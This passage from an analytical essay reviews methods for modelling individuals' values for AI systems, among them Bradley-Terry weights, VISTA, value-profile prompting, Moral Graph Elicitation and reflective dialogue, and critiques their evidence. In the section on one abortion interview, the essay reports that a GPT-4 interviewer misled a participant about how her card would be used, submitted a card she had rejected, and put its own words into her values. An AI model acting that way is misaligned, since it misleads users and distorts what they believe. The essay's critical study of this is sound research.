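Nearly all the evidence in this debate comes from reports on single projects. One report can show that a list of values omitted something important, or that a technique can reveal a concern, but not how common the concern is or whether another technique would have missed it.

Two systems for sharing knowledge at work come closer to allowing a comparison. The designers of BlueReach treated reputation as an incentive, expecting people to answer questions to look good. After a disappointing launch, they learned that people were afraid of looking foolish by asking questions. The designers of CodeCOOP used value sensitive design and considered this fear before they built anything. They made anonymous questions possible and worked out with managers how contributions would count in performance reviews, and their launch apparently went well.

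The contrast makes it plausible that asking about values early prevents expensive mistakes. But the two systems differed in more than design method, and teams are probably more willing to write up successful projects. A better test would be to give twenty teams the same brief, give half of them the list, and have every team write down the concerns they expect users to raise. The organisers could then build one version of the system and count how many of the users' complaints each team had predicted.

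## Systems that fit each user to a fixed set of features

A designer who takes a list of values into the field can still drop or redefine one after talking to people. Engineers who want a program to predict a user's choices have less room to do this, because they usually have to choose which features of a situation to include in a statistical model before estimating how much each one matters to the user. The table that weighed Ines's privacy against her security was a rough model of this kind.

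### The Bradley-Terry model

Many of these systems use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, or a close relative of it. For a choice between A and B, the formula is:

log-odds of choosing A = *w*₁ × (A₁ − B₁) + *w*₂ × (A₂ − B₂) + …

A₁ and B₁ are the amounts of the first feature in each option, and *w*₁ is the weight the person gives it. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B, so zero means the two choices are equally likely. Keswani and colleagues used this formula to identify which kidney decisions were close for each participant.

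In an invented kidney case, someone gives a weight of 0.8 to each dependent and 0.1 to each year of life gained. Patient A has two dependents and would gain 10 years. Patient B has none and would gain 20. The log-odds of choosing A are

0.8 × (2 − 0) + 0.1 × (10 − 20) = 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.6

which corresponds to a probability of about 65%. If she faced the same choice many times, she should pick A about two times in three. The model therefore allows for people who waver over close calls, as many participants in the kidney studies did.

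The model fits Marta, another invented user, less well. She first compares how many years of life each patient would gain. If the difference is five years or less, she gives the kidney to the patient with more dependents. Otherwise she ignores dependents and chooses the patient who would gain more years. Here the difference is ten years, so she chooses B, while the model favours A.

Different weights would not solve the problem, because no pair can fit both of Marta's preferences. She would choose a patient with one more dependent and five fewer years, so one dependent has to outweigh five years. But she has just turned down a patient with two more dependents and ten fewer years, so two dependents have to weigh less than ten years, which means one has to weigh less than five.

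Such errors may be rare, however. Suppose patients have 0, 1 or 2 dependents and would gain 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 years. With weights of 0.8 and 0.1, the model ranks the wrong patient higher in 10 of the 225 possible pairings. With weights of 0.6 and 0.1, it does so in only 6. So an additive model can predict about 97% of Marta's choices while misdescribing how she makes them.

An engineer could capture Marta's rule by adding a feature that counts dependents only when life-years are close, much as McKeever and Ridge write exceptions into a principle, but someone would first have to suspect the rule. The eight patient features in the 404-person study form 28 pairs that might interact like this, and each participant answered only 60 questions per session.

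### What people say they do

A participant in a real study described a rule like Marta's. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a kidney. The participants said which features mattered, chose one patient from each of three pairs and explained their choices. That participant put life-years first and considered dependents only if the life-years were close.

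Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise departed from simple weights. Three of them cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One explained that the suffering was enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Some counted time on the waiting list only after about five years, because the interviewer had told them people on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average. Two thought children mattered as dependents only if they were young.

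People also gave the same answer for different reasons. In one pair, patient A had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life, while patient B had no dependents and would gain 20. One participant chose A because A had waited longer. Another chose A because 10 more years could mean leaving behind a young adult rather than a child. A model fitted only to choices would treat these two answers as the same, and would need many more answers to tell the two participants apart.

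When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that weighing features and adding up the results was closest to their own. However, they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much. Four of the 20 participants changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature was relevant. One had said that a patient's working hours should not matter, but then began to use them as a sign of quality of life.

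The interviews covered only three choices per person, so they can't show that additive models predict badly, and Marta's case suggests that the models may predict quite well. People may also misdescribe how they decide. The interviews are better evidence that the models describe people's reasons poorly. This matters if a program has to justify a decision to the user or handle a case unlike the ones it learned from. Keswani and colleagues suggest combining rules with weights and adding short interviews to surveys. Adding interviews would cost more, but a single question might reveal a rule like Marta's.

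### Early systems that combined many people's weights

The first systems to act on such models were meant to make decisions for a whole society or organisation. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, worked on kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. They proceeded in four steps:

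1. They asked 100 people which attributes of a patient should and should not count. The most popular were age, health-related behaviour and general health. Only 18 responses favoured counting dependents, so the researchers left dependents out.
2. They reduced each attribute to two options: aged 30 or 70, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and healthy or with skin cancer in remission. This gave eight types of patient.
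3. Another 289 people compared every type with every other, and a Bradley-Terry model turned their choices into one score per type.
4. The matching program used the scores only to break ties between solutions that gave the largest possible number of transplants.

In simulations of five years of matching, the program matched the top-scoring type of patient nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring type. Almost all the effect was on pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order changed the results very little. Freedman and colleagues offered the system as a proof of concept and did not recommend using their scores for real patients.

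Their model pooled everyone's choices, so it did not represent any individual. In such a model, a probability of 65% means that about 65% of people would choose A, but it does not measure how firmly any of them would choose it.

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) fit a separate model with 23 weights to each of 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website, using about 18 million choices the visitors had made there. They then averaged the weights across visitors so that a self-driving car could pick an outcome in a split second. The averaged model chose the same outcome as a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of tests with two options and 95.1% of tests with ten.

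Averaging therefore lost little information, but the individual models may have been poor, because visitors had made only about 14 choices each. In a simulation with just ten features and 30 choices per voter, the group's fitted models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues report that later researchers improved the predictions by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, which lets the model use other visitors' choices to help estimate each visitor's weights.

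Averaging may also be unfair to minorities. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examined this problem in a simplified setting where everyone in a group has the same preferences. Suppose 60 voters give a feature a weight of +1 and 40 give it −1. The average is +0.2, so when options differ only in that feature, the system always chooses the one the 60 prefer.

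The most practical early system distributed donated food in Pittsburgh. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year with donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff of the charity 412 Food Rescue. Each participant built a model for choosing who should receive a donation. For every new donation, the models ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings by the Borda rule, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. On past data, the system's choices were fairer than the human dispatchers' and no less efficient.

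Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, but given the park experiment, their confidence is weak evidence that the models did. Many participants' models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy, which is better evidence. Some of these participants had made as many as 100 comparisons. But Lee and colleagues also found that the way people built their models may have influenced the beliefs they expressed, which would be preference construction.

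### VISTA

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, October 2026) describes a program designed to need fewer than ten answers from each new user, since few users would answer 100 questions before a program started to help them. The paper starts from Schwartz's premise that people largely share a structure of values and differ in their priorities. The program learns 32 numerical dimensions from the survey answers of thousands of people, rather than using Schwartz's categories, and then locates each new user on those dimensions.

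The system works as follows:

1. **Inferring values.** A neural network reads the statements a user has agreed with and estimates the user's position on the 32 dimensions, along with how uncertain each estimate is.
2. **Predicting answers.** A second network scores each possible answer to a new question, given that position, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the scores into probabilities. Because this network reads the text of an answer, it can score statements that were not in its training data.
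3. **Choosing the next question.** For every question not yet asked, the program estimates how much the answer would help it predict the user's other answers, and it asks the most useful one. A question about the importance of religion might help predict views on marriage, abortion and immigration. After that, a question about prayer might add little.
4. **Stopping.** The program stops when the best remaining question is worth less than a set fraction of what the first one was worth. If the fraction were a tenth and the first question scored 0.50, it would stop once no question scored above 0.05.
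5. **Steering.** Another network converts the user's position into a small change to the internal activity of a language model, which pushes its answers towards the user's. The language model itself stays the same for everyone.

#### Tests with full sets of answers

Xu and colleagues used three datasets. The largest came from the World Values Survey, in which 5,652 American and British people each responded to about 130 statements on subjects such as religion, politics and trust. The second, PrimeX, covered 858 Americans' opinions and their general beliefs about the world, such as whether it is safe. The third consisted of simulated people with tastes in spicy and vegetarian food. Their choices were so noisy that even someone who knew their tastes perfectly could predict only 66% of those choices.

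The table gives the percentage of unseen answers that each method predicted correctly. The "average profile" rows use no information about the individual.

| Method | World Values Survey | PrimeX | Simulated tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, average profile | 63.3 | 60.9 | 50.4 |
| Language model, user's answers in the prompt | 62.3 | 62.9 | 51.9 |
| Language model, steered by user's profile | 64.9 | 63.3 | 61.4 |
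| Value networks alone, average profile | 72.7 | 61.5 | 49.7 |
| Value networks alone, user's profile | 78.9 | 63.2 | 62.5 |

Steering worked at least as well as putting the user's answers in the prompt, and the two were nearly tied on PrimeX. The comparison used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model much weaker than those now available, and a stronger model might make much better use of answers in its prompt.

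The last two rows provide the best evidence for the approach, because they show that a short list of numbers can hold information about an individual. On the World Values Survey, knowing the user's profile raised accuracy by about six percentage points, and by about twelve on questions that divided people. PAL, an earlier method that places each person between several learned prototypes, did almost as well, at 78.0%.

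Much of that information did not reach the language model. The steered model got 64.9% of the survey answers right. Always giving the most common answer would have got about 73% right, since 27% of the answers differed from it. Steering moved the model's answers closer to the user's, but the unsteered model had started below that 73%.

The system was also least accurate when people held minority views. The steered model predicted a PrimeX respondent's minority view only 24.4% of the time. This was 11.2 points better than with an average profile, but steering lowered accuracy by 3.7 points when the respondent agreed with the majority.

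#### Tests with few questions

On the World Values Survey, VISTA stopped after an average of 8.1 of 131 available questions and achieved about 94% of the improvement that a user's full set of answers would have brought. The standard method for adaptive tests, which places everyone on a single scale, stopped after 6.7 questions and achieved 31%, or 42% with the most favourable stopping rule. A single scale poorly fits a survey that ranges from religion to science, so this method is fairly easy to outperform.

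The 94% is a share of a small improvement. VISTA's lead over the most favourable version of the standard method was 1.65 percentage points, which implies that the full questionnaire added only about three points. On PrimeX, VISTA kept 62.5% of the improvement with about a quarter of the questions, and the standard method did about as well with slightly more questions. On the simulated tastes, the standard method stopped earlier than VISTA and kept nearly as large a share of its own improvement.

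#### Writing in the user's place

Xu and colleagues also had a language model write short opinions for 686 PrimeX respondents, and a second model judged which side each text took. Texts written from the respondent's own profile matched the respondent's answer 1.2 percentage points more often than texts written from an average profile. When the researchers instead described the respondent's beliefs in the prompt, the language model recited them in 77.6% of its texts, often drifting off topic, compared with 0.9% of VISTA's texts.

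A system can take a user's side without giving the user's reasons. The researchers predicted which answer each user would choose and trained VISTA on other people's explanations for that answer. One respondent wrote that retirement income was mainly an individual responsibility, "with a little help from government". In VISTA's text for this person, the government had "no business being involved". The text took the right side but left out the qualification, which may have been the part the respondent would most want a program to remember.

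### Choosing which values apply

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, November 2026) describes a related system that keeps Schwartz's categories. It starts from a user's centred scores on the 57-item questionnaire. When the user asks for advice, a language model rates each of the nineteen values 0, 0.5 or 1 for relevance to the question. The program multiplies each rating by the user's score for that value and tells the advising model to favour the two values with the highest results.

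Suppose Lena, from the earlier example, asks whether to read her father's messages, and the relevance ratings are as follows:

| Value | Lena's centred score | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence-caring | +1.33 | 1 | +1.33 |
| Security-personal | +0.67 | 1 | +0.67 |
| Tradition | −0.67 | 0.5 | −0.33 |
| Power-dominance | −2.00 | 0.5 | −1.00 |

If no other value scored higher, the advising model would favour caring and security and play down power and tradition. Privacy could affect the advice only through another category.

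Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested the system on 152 real value profiles and 1,501 dilemmas that a language model had written. Selecting two values worked better than giving the model all nineteen, and better than telling it the user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics. Combining this selection with extra training for each value worked best. Values such as power and achievement were the hardest to bring out.

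The relevance step is a sensible response to the complaint that fixed lists ignore context, and it follows Schwartz's view that a value affects action only when it is relevant. But only the relevance changes from case to case, so Lena's score for caring is the same whether she is dealing with her father, a neighbour or her employer. The researchers also measured whether the advice expressed the user's questionnaire scores, and say that predicting users' choices was not their goal. Their results therefore can't show whether Lena would recognise the advice as her own.

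### Strengths and strained assumptions

These systems take little of a user's time, and because they score everyone on the same dimensions, researchers can compare people and detect changes in a population. Simple versions are also easy to audit. Anyone can see a weight of 0.8 per dependent and object to it, and Freedman and colleagues could find out which patients would lose from their scores before any real patient was affected. VISTA's 32 numbers are harder to inspect. The researchers had to work out afterwards that its main direction of steering on the World Values Survey corresponded to religious traditionalism.

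VISTA needs to ask only a few questions because it predicts a user's other answers from those of people who answered similarly. This works well for someone whose views go together in the usual way, but it is riskier for a devout person who favours open borders, because the program will predict from her answer about religion that she opposes them. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring how well a user's answers fit the common pattern and asking more questions when the fit is poor, but they haven't built this yet.

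The approach also assumes that a person's weights stay the same long enough to measure. In the 404-person kidney study, Keswani and colleagues found that prediction errors were 5 to 16% higher for participants whose answers and ways of deciding both shifted than for the most stable participants. The model explains only part of the extra error, because no method can predict random answers.

The assumption most relevant to the dispute over situated values is that one set of weights serves for every relationship. None of these studies tested it directly. The kidney patients were strangers, and VISTA's researchers turned the survey into a series of two-sided statements, such as whether religion is important in the respondent's life. They acknowledge that general values predict everyday behaviour less well than values tied to a context, and that it is still unknown whether a profile built from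 such statements would help with concrete dilemmas. Ines's answers to VISTA might well show that she cares about privacy, but more questions from the same survey would not reveal that she treats her sister and her employer differently unless a question mentioned one of them.

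## Systems that interview users about their values

A language model generates each question from the designers' instructions and the conversation so far. It can therefore ask Ines about her sister as soon as Ines mentions her, even if nobody foresaw that the sister would matter. If Ines says that privacy is important except within the family, the model might ask whether her sister may read her messages, and if not, why not. VISTA, by contrast, chooses from prewritten questions.

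Follow-up questions are also useful if people construct their preferences as they answer, because a survey that takes only the first answer may record a view the person hasn't finished working out. An interviewer can describe a case that conflicts with that answer and ask again. The second answer may be more considered, but the interviewer has also had more opportunity to influence it.

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tests *generative active task elicitation*, a method in which a language model asks a user open questions or invents borderline cases for the user to judge. One topic was when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Users' answers were often more informative than instructions they wrote themselves or examples they labelled.

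### Moral Graph Elicitation

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, aim to find values that a chatbot such as ChatGPT should follow with everyone. They adapt Charles Taylor's philosophy and define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and intimate enough for a real conversation. Only the criterion of intimacy reflects a value, because intimacy is part of what she cares about in the friendship.

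Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, begins with a concrete question to ChatGPT. In the trial, participants could choose a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion, a parent's question about a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, or a question about the weapons that the rioters of 6 January used. The interview then goes like this:

1. The participant says what ChatGPT should consider in its answer.
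2. The language model GPT-4 asks what she pays attention to when she makes similar choices herself. If she replies with a slogan or a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule protects. It can also ask for a story from her own life, or about someone she admires.
3. The model sets aside criteria that are only means to an end and turns the rest into a *values card*, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to.
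4. The program checks whether an earlier participant's card expresses the same value. If one does, it shows her that card instead of her own.
5. She asks for changes until she is satisfied.

The list can distinguish between people who use the same word for a value. In one example, one person who values honesty pays attention to doubts about her evidence, while another notices bodily sensations that indicate whether she fully endorses what she is saying.

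### One card about abortion

Klingefjord and colleagues publish a complete interview with a participant whose first answer was that the girl should not have an abortion, because it would be murder. The model asked for a personal story, and she said that in college she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was more concerned about herself. Since then, she said, her faith had matured and she had changed her mind. When the model asked what she paid attention to in such moments, she mentioned other people's feelings, her own fear, and consequences she had not fully considered. She added that the Bible offers guidance for almost any circumstance.

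The model then showed her a card called "Religious Adherence", which said that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. It listed four things to attend to:

- situations where the user's religious beliefs guide her decisions
- feelings of loyalty and blessing when she follows religious principles
- actions that fit her beliefs
- the consequences of not following them

She accepted the card for Christians only. She considers other religions false, so encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow theirs would violate her own faith. The model replied that the card was specific to her and would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with all users. She refused again, and the model asked her to think only about her own conversations. She then said yes, "but only with fellow Christians", and the model submitted the card without changing it.

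The model's assurance was misleading, because the cards go into a shared structure meant to guide answers to everyone. The card also supports something she had rejected twice, and it leaves out other people's feelings and her change of mind. She had never mentioned loyalty or blessing, and those words may have come from the model or another participant's card. One transcript can't show how often this happens, but Klingefjord and colleagues present this one as a success.

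### From cards to a ranking

The next task is to decide which cards are wiser than others in a given context, which is a short description such as "when advising someone in distress". One card is wiser than another if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other in that context. The wiser card may clarify what was really important about the other value, or balance that value against something else.

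GPT-4 writes a story about an imaginary person who moves from one card's value to another's, and participants say whether that person has become wiser. In one story, the narrator relies on discipline and ends up exhausted, then discovers that curiosity about astronomy keeps her researching for hours. If most participants agree that she has become wiser, the program draws an arrow from the discipline card to the curiosity card. The cards, contexts and arrows form the *moral graph*.

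The program ranks the cards with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages. Each card passes part of its score along its arrows to wiser cards. Suppose that arrows run from A to C, from B to C, and from C to D. If every card starts with 0.15 and passes on 85% of its score, the results are:

A = B = 0.15

C = 0.15 + 0.85 × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.405

D = 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.405 ≈ 0.494

D ranks first, although only one arrow points to it, because the support for C also counts toward D. Counting arrows alone would have put C first. The method can therefore rank a wiser card above a more popular one, but D's position depends entirely on the people who judged one story.

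"Religious Adherence" was in a part of the graph about religion, where the winning card was "Faith-anchored personal growth". Under that card, ChatGPT should consider the person's own relationship with her faith and her conscience. The interview participant thought the Bible had already settled the question, so she might well call this a different value rather than a wiser version of hers.

People rarely disagreed about which way an arrow should point. The researchers dropped only 2 of 71 possible arrows for this reason, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's earlier report on the trial, *OpenAI x DFT*. But they had designed the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The agreement would be more impressive if other participants had read an equally persuasive story about someone who moves from curiosity to discipline. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge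 that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people.

### The trial with 500 Americans

The 500 participants were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Half of them finished within 15 minutes, and 97% reached a values card. The final graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants said they felt well represented. The method also scored higher on questions about trust and fairness than Pol.is, a website where people vote on one another's statements, which was tested with separate samples.

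Klingefjord and colleagues also argue that the graph reveals expertise. They found 60 conversations in which a participant had had an abortion or considered one. The most common card in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as the program added more people's judgments, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This evidence concerns a single card, which came from only 22% of those conversations, or about 13 people, so most of the participants treated as experts had expressed some other value.

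In another test, participants judged which cards would be wise to apply to the question they had chosen. They picked 38.2% of the cards from that question and 38.3% of those from the other two. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the cards apply to new situations. They may be right, but the program had selected cards that resembled each participant's own, which would make the rates more similar. The rates could also be equal because many cards are so general that they fit advice about abortion and advice about homework equally well.

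### What it means to feel represented

The 89.1% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because people in the park experiment accepted reversed answers as their own. The trial also had only 85 cards for about 500 people, so most participants probably received a card that the program had first written for someone else, yet 95% felt that their merged card represented them well. Either many people share very similar values, or the cards are easy to accept.

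The program could help decide between these by showing each participant her own card and a stranger's card about the same question, and asking which better describes her. If people often chose the stranger's, their earlier approval would be weak evidence that their own cards described them.

A second figure, 89%, is the share of participants who said their card's position was fair when they saw it next to one that others considered wiser and one that others considered less wise. An appendix describes this as the share who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, but participants could think the position was fair and still prefer their own value.

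People who like an interview are also more likely to finish it. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) found that respondents rated an AI interview as more motivating and engaging than a standard survey, but completion rates differed between conditions, and only people who finished gave ratings. A feeling of insight also doesn't show that a profile is correct. In the trial, 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026), participants also reported understanding their preferences better after an AI interview about their taste in pictures.

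The endorsements show that few participants found their cards plainly wrong, although they had a chance to object. The trial did not test whether a card could predict its owner's choices. Participants judged only the process, since no chatbot was using the graph yet. The Meaning Alignment Institute expected satisfaction to fall once the graph had consequences that some people disliked.

### What the group has published since

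In 2024 the researchers were training a model on a larger moral graph to find out whether users would prefer it. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord had sought a grant for this kind of training, but the grant's closing report contains no results.

Their later publications are mostly theoretical. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents values cards as one example of "thick models of value", structured records that can include why something matters and how it relates to other values. The paper argues that a ranking of preferences can't show whether someone puts her career before her relationships because of ambition or social pressure. It also argues that nobody can choose good comparison questions without some theory of values. For example, to find out whether a person has integrity, an interviewer has to know that choices between truth and kindness are relevant.

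Both arguments are good reasons to ask for more than rankings, but they don't show that the cards are accurate. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, and say it is an open question whether such values can reliably guide an AI agent in ways users would endorse. In February 2026, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Model Integrity and Character* compared the lists on the cards with the account of honesty that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. None of these publications reports a new round of interviews, so the first trial is still the main evidence for the method.

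### Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents a system that learns what a value means to one person. In the first study, the value was respect. Participants watched a simulated farm worker collect apples on a small grid divided into four orchards, one belonging to the worker and the others to its neighbours. The system had to learn when each participant would call the worker's behaviour respectful.

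The first of two loops helps the user to work out her view:

1. The system sorts recordings of the worker's behaviour into clusters and picks a typical one from each, so that the user sees varied examples.
2. She says whether the worker is being respectful in each recording, and why.
3. A language model guesses which features she is relying on and suggests others.
4. She says whether the guess is right and whether the suggestions matter to her. If her view has changed, she can judge the examples again.

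*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example in which the model guesses that the user wants the worker to stay in its own orchard. The model suggests that she could also consider whether the worker picks up garbage or steals its neighbours' apples.

The second loop looks for gaps in what the system has learned. The model estimates the probability *p* that the user would call a new recording respectful and the probability *q* that she would call it disrespectful. Its uncertainty is

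1 − |*p* − *q*|

If *p* is 0.95 and *q* is 0.05 for one recording, its uncertainty is 0.10. If they are 0.55 and 0.45 for a second recording, its uncertainty is 0.90, so the system would ask her about the second. It adds her explanation to the conversation and repeats the process until no recording is too uncertain. The language model then uses the whole conversation to predict her other verdicts. To save time, the studies allowed at most one repetition of each loop.

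### The two studies

The first study had 21 participants. The second had nine, who decided what a self-driving car should do in dilemmas from the Moral Machine. After the dialogue, each participant labelled 50 cases. The researchers used 20 of these to test the system and up to 30 to train conventional neural networks for comparison. The table shows the percentage of test cases that each method predicted correctly. For respect, respectful and disrespectful cases count equally towards the percentage. Guessing would score about 50% in both studies.

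| Method | Respect | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue system | 68 | 65 |
| Language model without the reflective dialogue | 59 | 53 |
| Network trained on one person's 30 labels | 59 | 79 |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48 | 77 |

Participants had different ideas of respect. They mentioned twelve features in total, and only two participants used the same set. One cared only whether the worker stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven features each. Some features depended on what had happened earlier, such as whether a neighbour had intruded first or whether the owner was away. This variation supports the claim that one word can cover many outlooks, and it explains why the network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing. The study doesn't show that any one person's idea of respect changes between relationships, because the setting was always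 the same farm.

Participants agreed more about the car, where the conventional networks did better than the dialogue system. Blair and colleagues point out that their system needs fewer examples, only six per person in this study. But the dialogue took 18 minutes on average, while labelling all 50 cases took 12. At that speed, a user could label 30 cases in about seven minutes and get better predictions. However, those networks received a list of the relevant features for each dilemma. Networks given only pictures scored 67% when trained on one person's labels and 77% when trained on everyone's. The dialogue seems most useful when people disagree and nobody knows in advance which features matter.

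Blair and colleagues attribute the gains of 9 and 12 percentage points to reflection. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 13 points in the first study and 4 to 27 in the second, so the size of the second gain is very uncertain. The dialogue system also had more information, because it knew how the user had responded to its guesses. It may have had more examples too. The 2024 version says the comparison model used only the explanations from the first stage, while the 2025 version says the model's examples came from both stages.

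Another problem is that participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue, which may have changed their views. If the model's suggestion convinces someone that a respectful worker picks up garbage, her labels will reflect that new view, which the dialogue system has recorded. The comparison model may have only her earlier view, and will lose points for applying it correctly. Several participants said that the suggestions had changed their idea of respect. The gain was no smaller in the second study, where fewer people revised their answers. This counts against changed views as the explanation for the gain, but nine people are too few to rule it out. Collecting some labels before the dialogue would have helped to test this.

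### When the interviewer supplies the words

One objection to both systems is that the interviewer may suggest a value to the user instead of eliciting one. In the abortion interview, the model asked whether consulting the Bible made the participant feel more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values. She answered yes to both, largely in the model's words. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) cites a study of a diary-writing assistant in which users adopted the model's emotional framing instead of their own. In the paper's own randomised trial of a reflection chatbot, repeated demands to decide were linked to greater career doubt at the end, while flattery was not linked to any outcome. Designers who worry only about flattery may therefore overlook other kinds of pressure. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) and *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026)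 argue that language models can shift value priorities and moral judgments.

Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long dialogue, it is hard to distinguish what users would have said themselves from suggestions they merely accepted. Their warning is about systems that store values as plain text, but values cards come from the same kind of dialogue.

The designers have some safeguards. Klingefjord and colleagues ask participants about their own past choices, on the theory that people who have never lived by a value will struggle to say what they attend to when acting on it. Participants can also edit their cards, and outsiders can compare a card with the conversation that produced it. Blair and colleagues' system asks users to explain why each guess or suggestion does or doesn't matter to them.

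These checks should catch many descriptions that the user finds wrong, although they failed in the abortion interview. They are much less useful when she has sincerely adopted the interviewer's idea, because she will confirm it. It would take little extra work to mark each phrase in a profile with the person or program that used it first, and this would have made "loyalty" and "blessing" stand out at once.

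### Adaptive and fixed questions

To find out whether follow-up questions are worth the effort, researchers need to compare them with a fixed list of questions. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) reviews the designs of similar studies and finds few such comparisons. Park and colleagues' 2024 study, for example, used two-hour AI interviews with 1,052 people to predict their survey answers and behaviour in experiments, but had no fixed-question control. Other studies gave the fixed and follow-up interviews to different people, and one of these measured the coverage and length of the answers rather than how well they predicted anything.

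The 2026 paper concludes in its subtitle that interviews elicit "traits, not decision policies". If that is right, an hour-long interview might reveal that Ines is private and protective, but not how much money her father would have to lose before she read his messages. Asking her to judge concrete cases, the method Blair and colleagues use, seems a better way to find out.

### One graph or one person

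The moral graph is meant to produce a shared result. When two participants prefer different cards, the program looks for a third that both consider wiser, and it leaves out an arrow if people can't agree on its direction. This is reasonable for a public chatbot, but it discards much of what distinguishes participants. Participants also describe what ChatGPT should attend to, which may differ from what they would do themselves. For example, a woman might want a chatbot to stay neutral about abortion but still try to talk her own niece out of one.

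Blair and colleagues keep each person's conversation separate, so their system is closer to what Ines would need. A designer could also adapt the values cards for her by leaving them unmerged and noting on each one which relationship she was describing. The card about her sister might then list whether either sister passes on what she learns, and the card about her employer might list who has power over her pay.

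## How to tell whether a person's values were captured or changed

Suppose an interviewer has written a card for each of Ines's relationships. To check whether the cards are right, the designers could use them to predict answers she hasn't given yet, compare them with what she does, ask whether she recognises herself in them, or let her correct them. The cards can pass one of these tests and fail the others.

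| Test | What a good result shows | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting new answers | The profile holds information beyond what she said | Her reasons, and whether the interview changed her answers |
| Matching conduct | The profile fits what she does when something is at stake | Values she fails to live up to, and choices she rarely faces |
| Endorsement | Nothing in the profile strikes her as plainly wrong | Errors she overlooks, and ideas she picked up from the interviewer |
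| Correction | She can find a mistake and fix it | Mistakes she doesn't notice or can't put into words |

Conduct can be a misleading test of a person's values, even though it seems the most demanding one. Ines might resolve not to read messages from her father's old friends, then read one anyway and be ashamed. Even if a program correctly predicted that she would read it, we would be wrong to conclude that she doesn't care about his privacy.

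When people are shown a description of their values, a rejection is more informative than an endorsement. Given the results of the park experiment, approval rates like those in the moral graph trial can't prove much, but if someone rejects a description twice, that is good evidence against it.

For correction to work, Ines has to see the profile, understand it and notice the error, and the program has to behave differently afterwards. She probably couldn't understand VISTA's 32 numbers. Designers could test all of these steps by planting a false line, such as "always puts safety before privacy", in some users' profiles, then counting how many users remove it and checking whether the program's advice changes. They would have to tell users about the false line afterwards, since false feedback can permanently change people's opinions.

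### The limit that instability sets

Researchers use prediction more than the other tests, but its accuracy is limited when people answer the same case inconsistently. On one hard kidney case, participants gave their usual answer 86% of the time on average. If a person gives her usual answer at that rate and varies from it at random, a program that always predicts her usual answer will be right 86% of the time, and no other fixed prediction can do better.

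Her own earlier answer is a worse guide. Two of her answers agree if both are the usual one or both are the unusual one, which happens with a probability of

0.86² + 0.14² = 0.7396 + 0.0196 ≈ 0.76

A program's predictions can match a person's answers more often than her own earlier answers do. This doesn't mean that the program knows her better than she does, because it always predicts her usual answer, while her earlier answer is sometimes an unusual one for her.

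The 86% ceiling holds only if nothing about the occasion helps predict her answer. If she gives her less common answer mainly late at night, a program that is given the time can exceed it, though it may be predicting tiredness rather than values.

Counting correct predictions also hides whether a program has recorded that she wavers. The *Brier score* addresses this by asking for a probability and averaging the squared error, so lower is better. A program that is certain of her usual answer has an error of 0 on 86% of occasions and 1 on the rest, for an average of 0.14. A program that gives her usual answer a probability of 0.86 averages

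0.86 × 0.14² + 0.14 × 0.86² ≈ 0.12

Both programs are 86% accurate, but only the second represents how firmly she holds the view.

### Scoring a model against the person's own consistency

Researchers often allow for instability by putting the same questions to people twice and dividing:

normalised accuracy = how often the model matches the person ÷ how often the person matches herself

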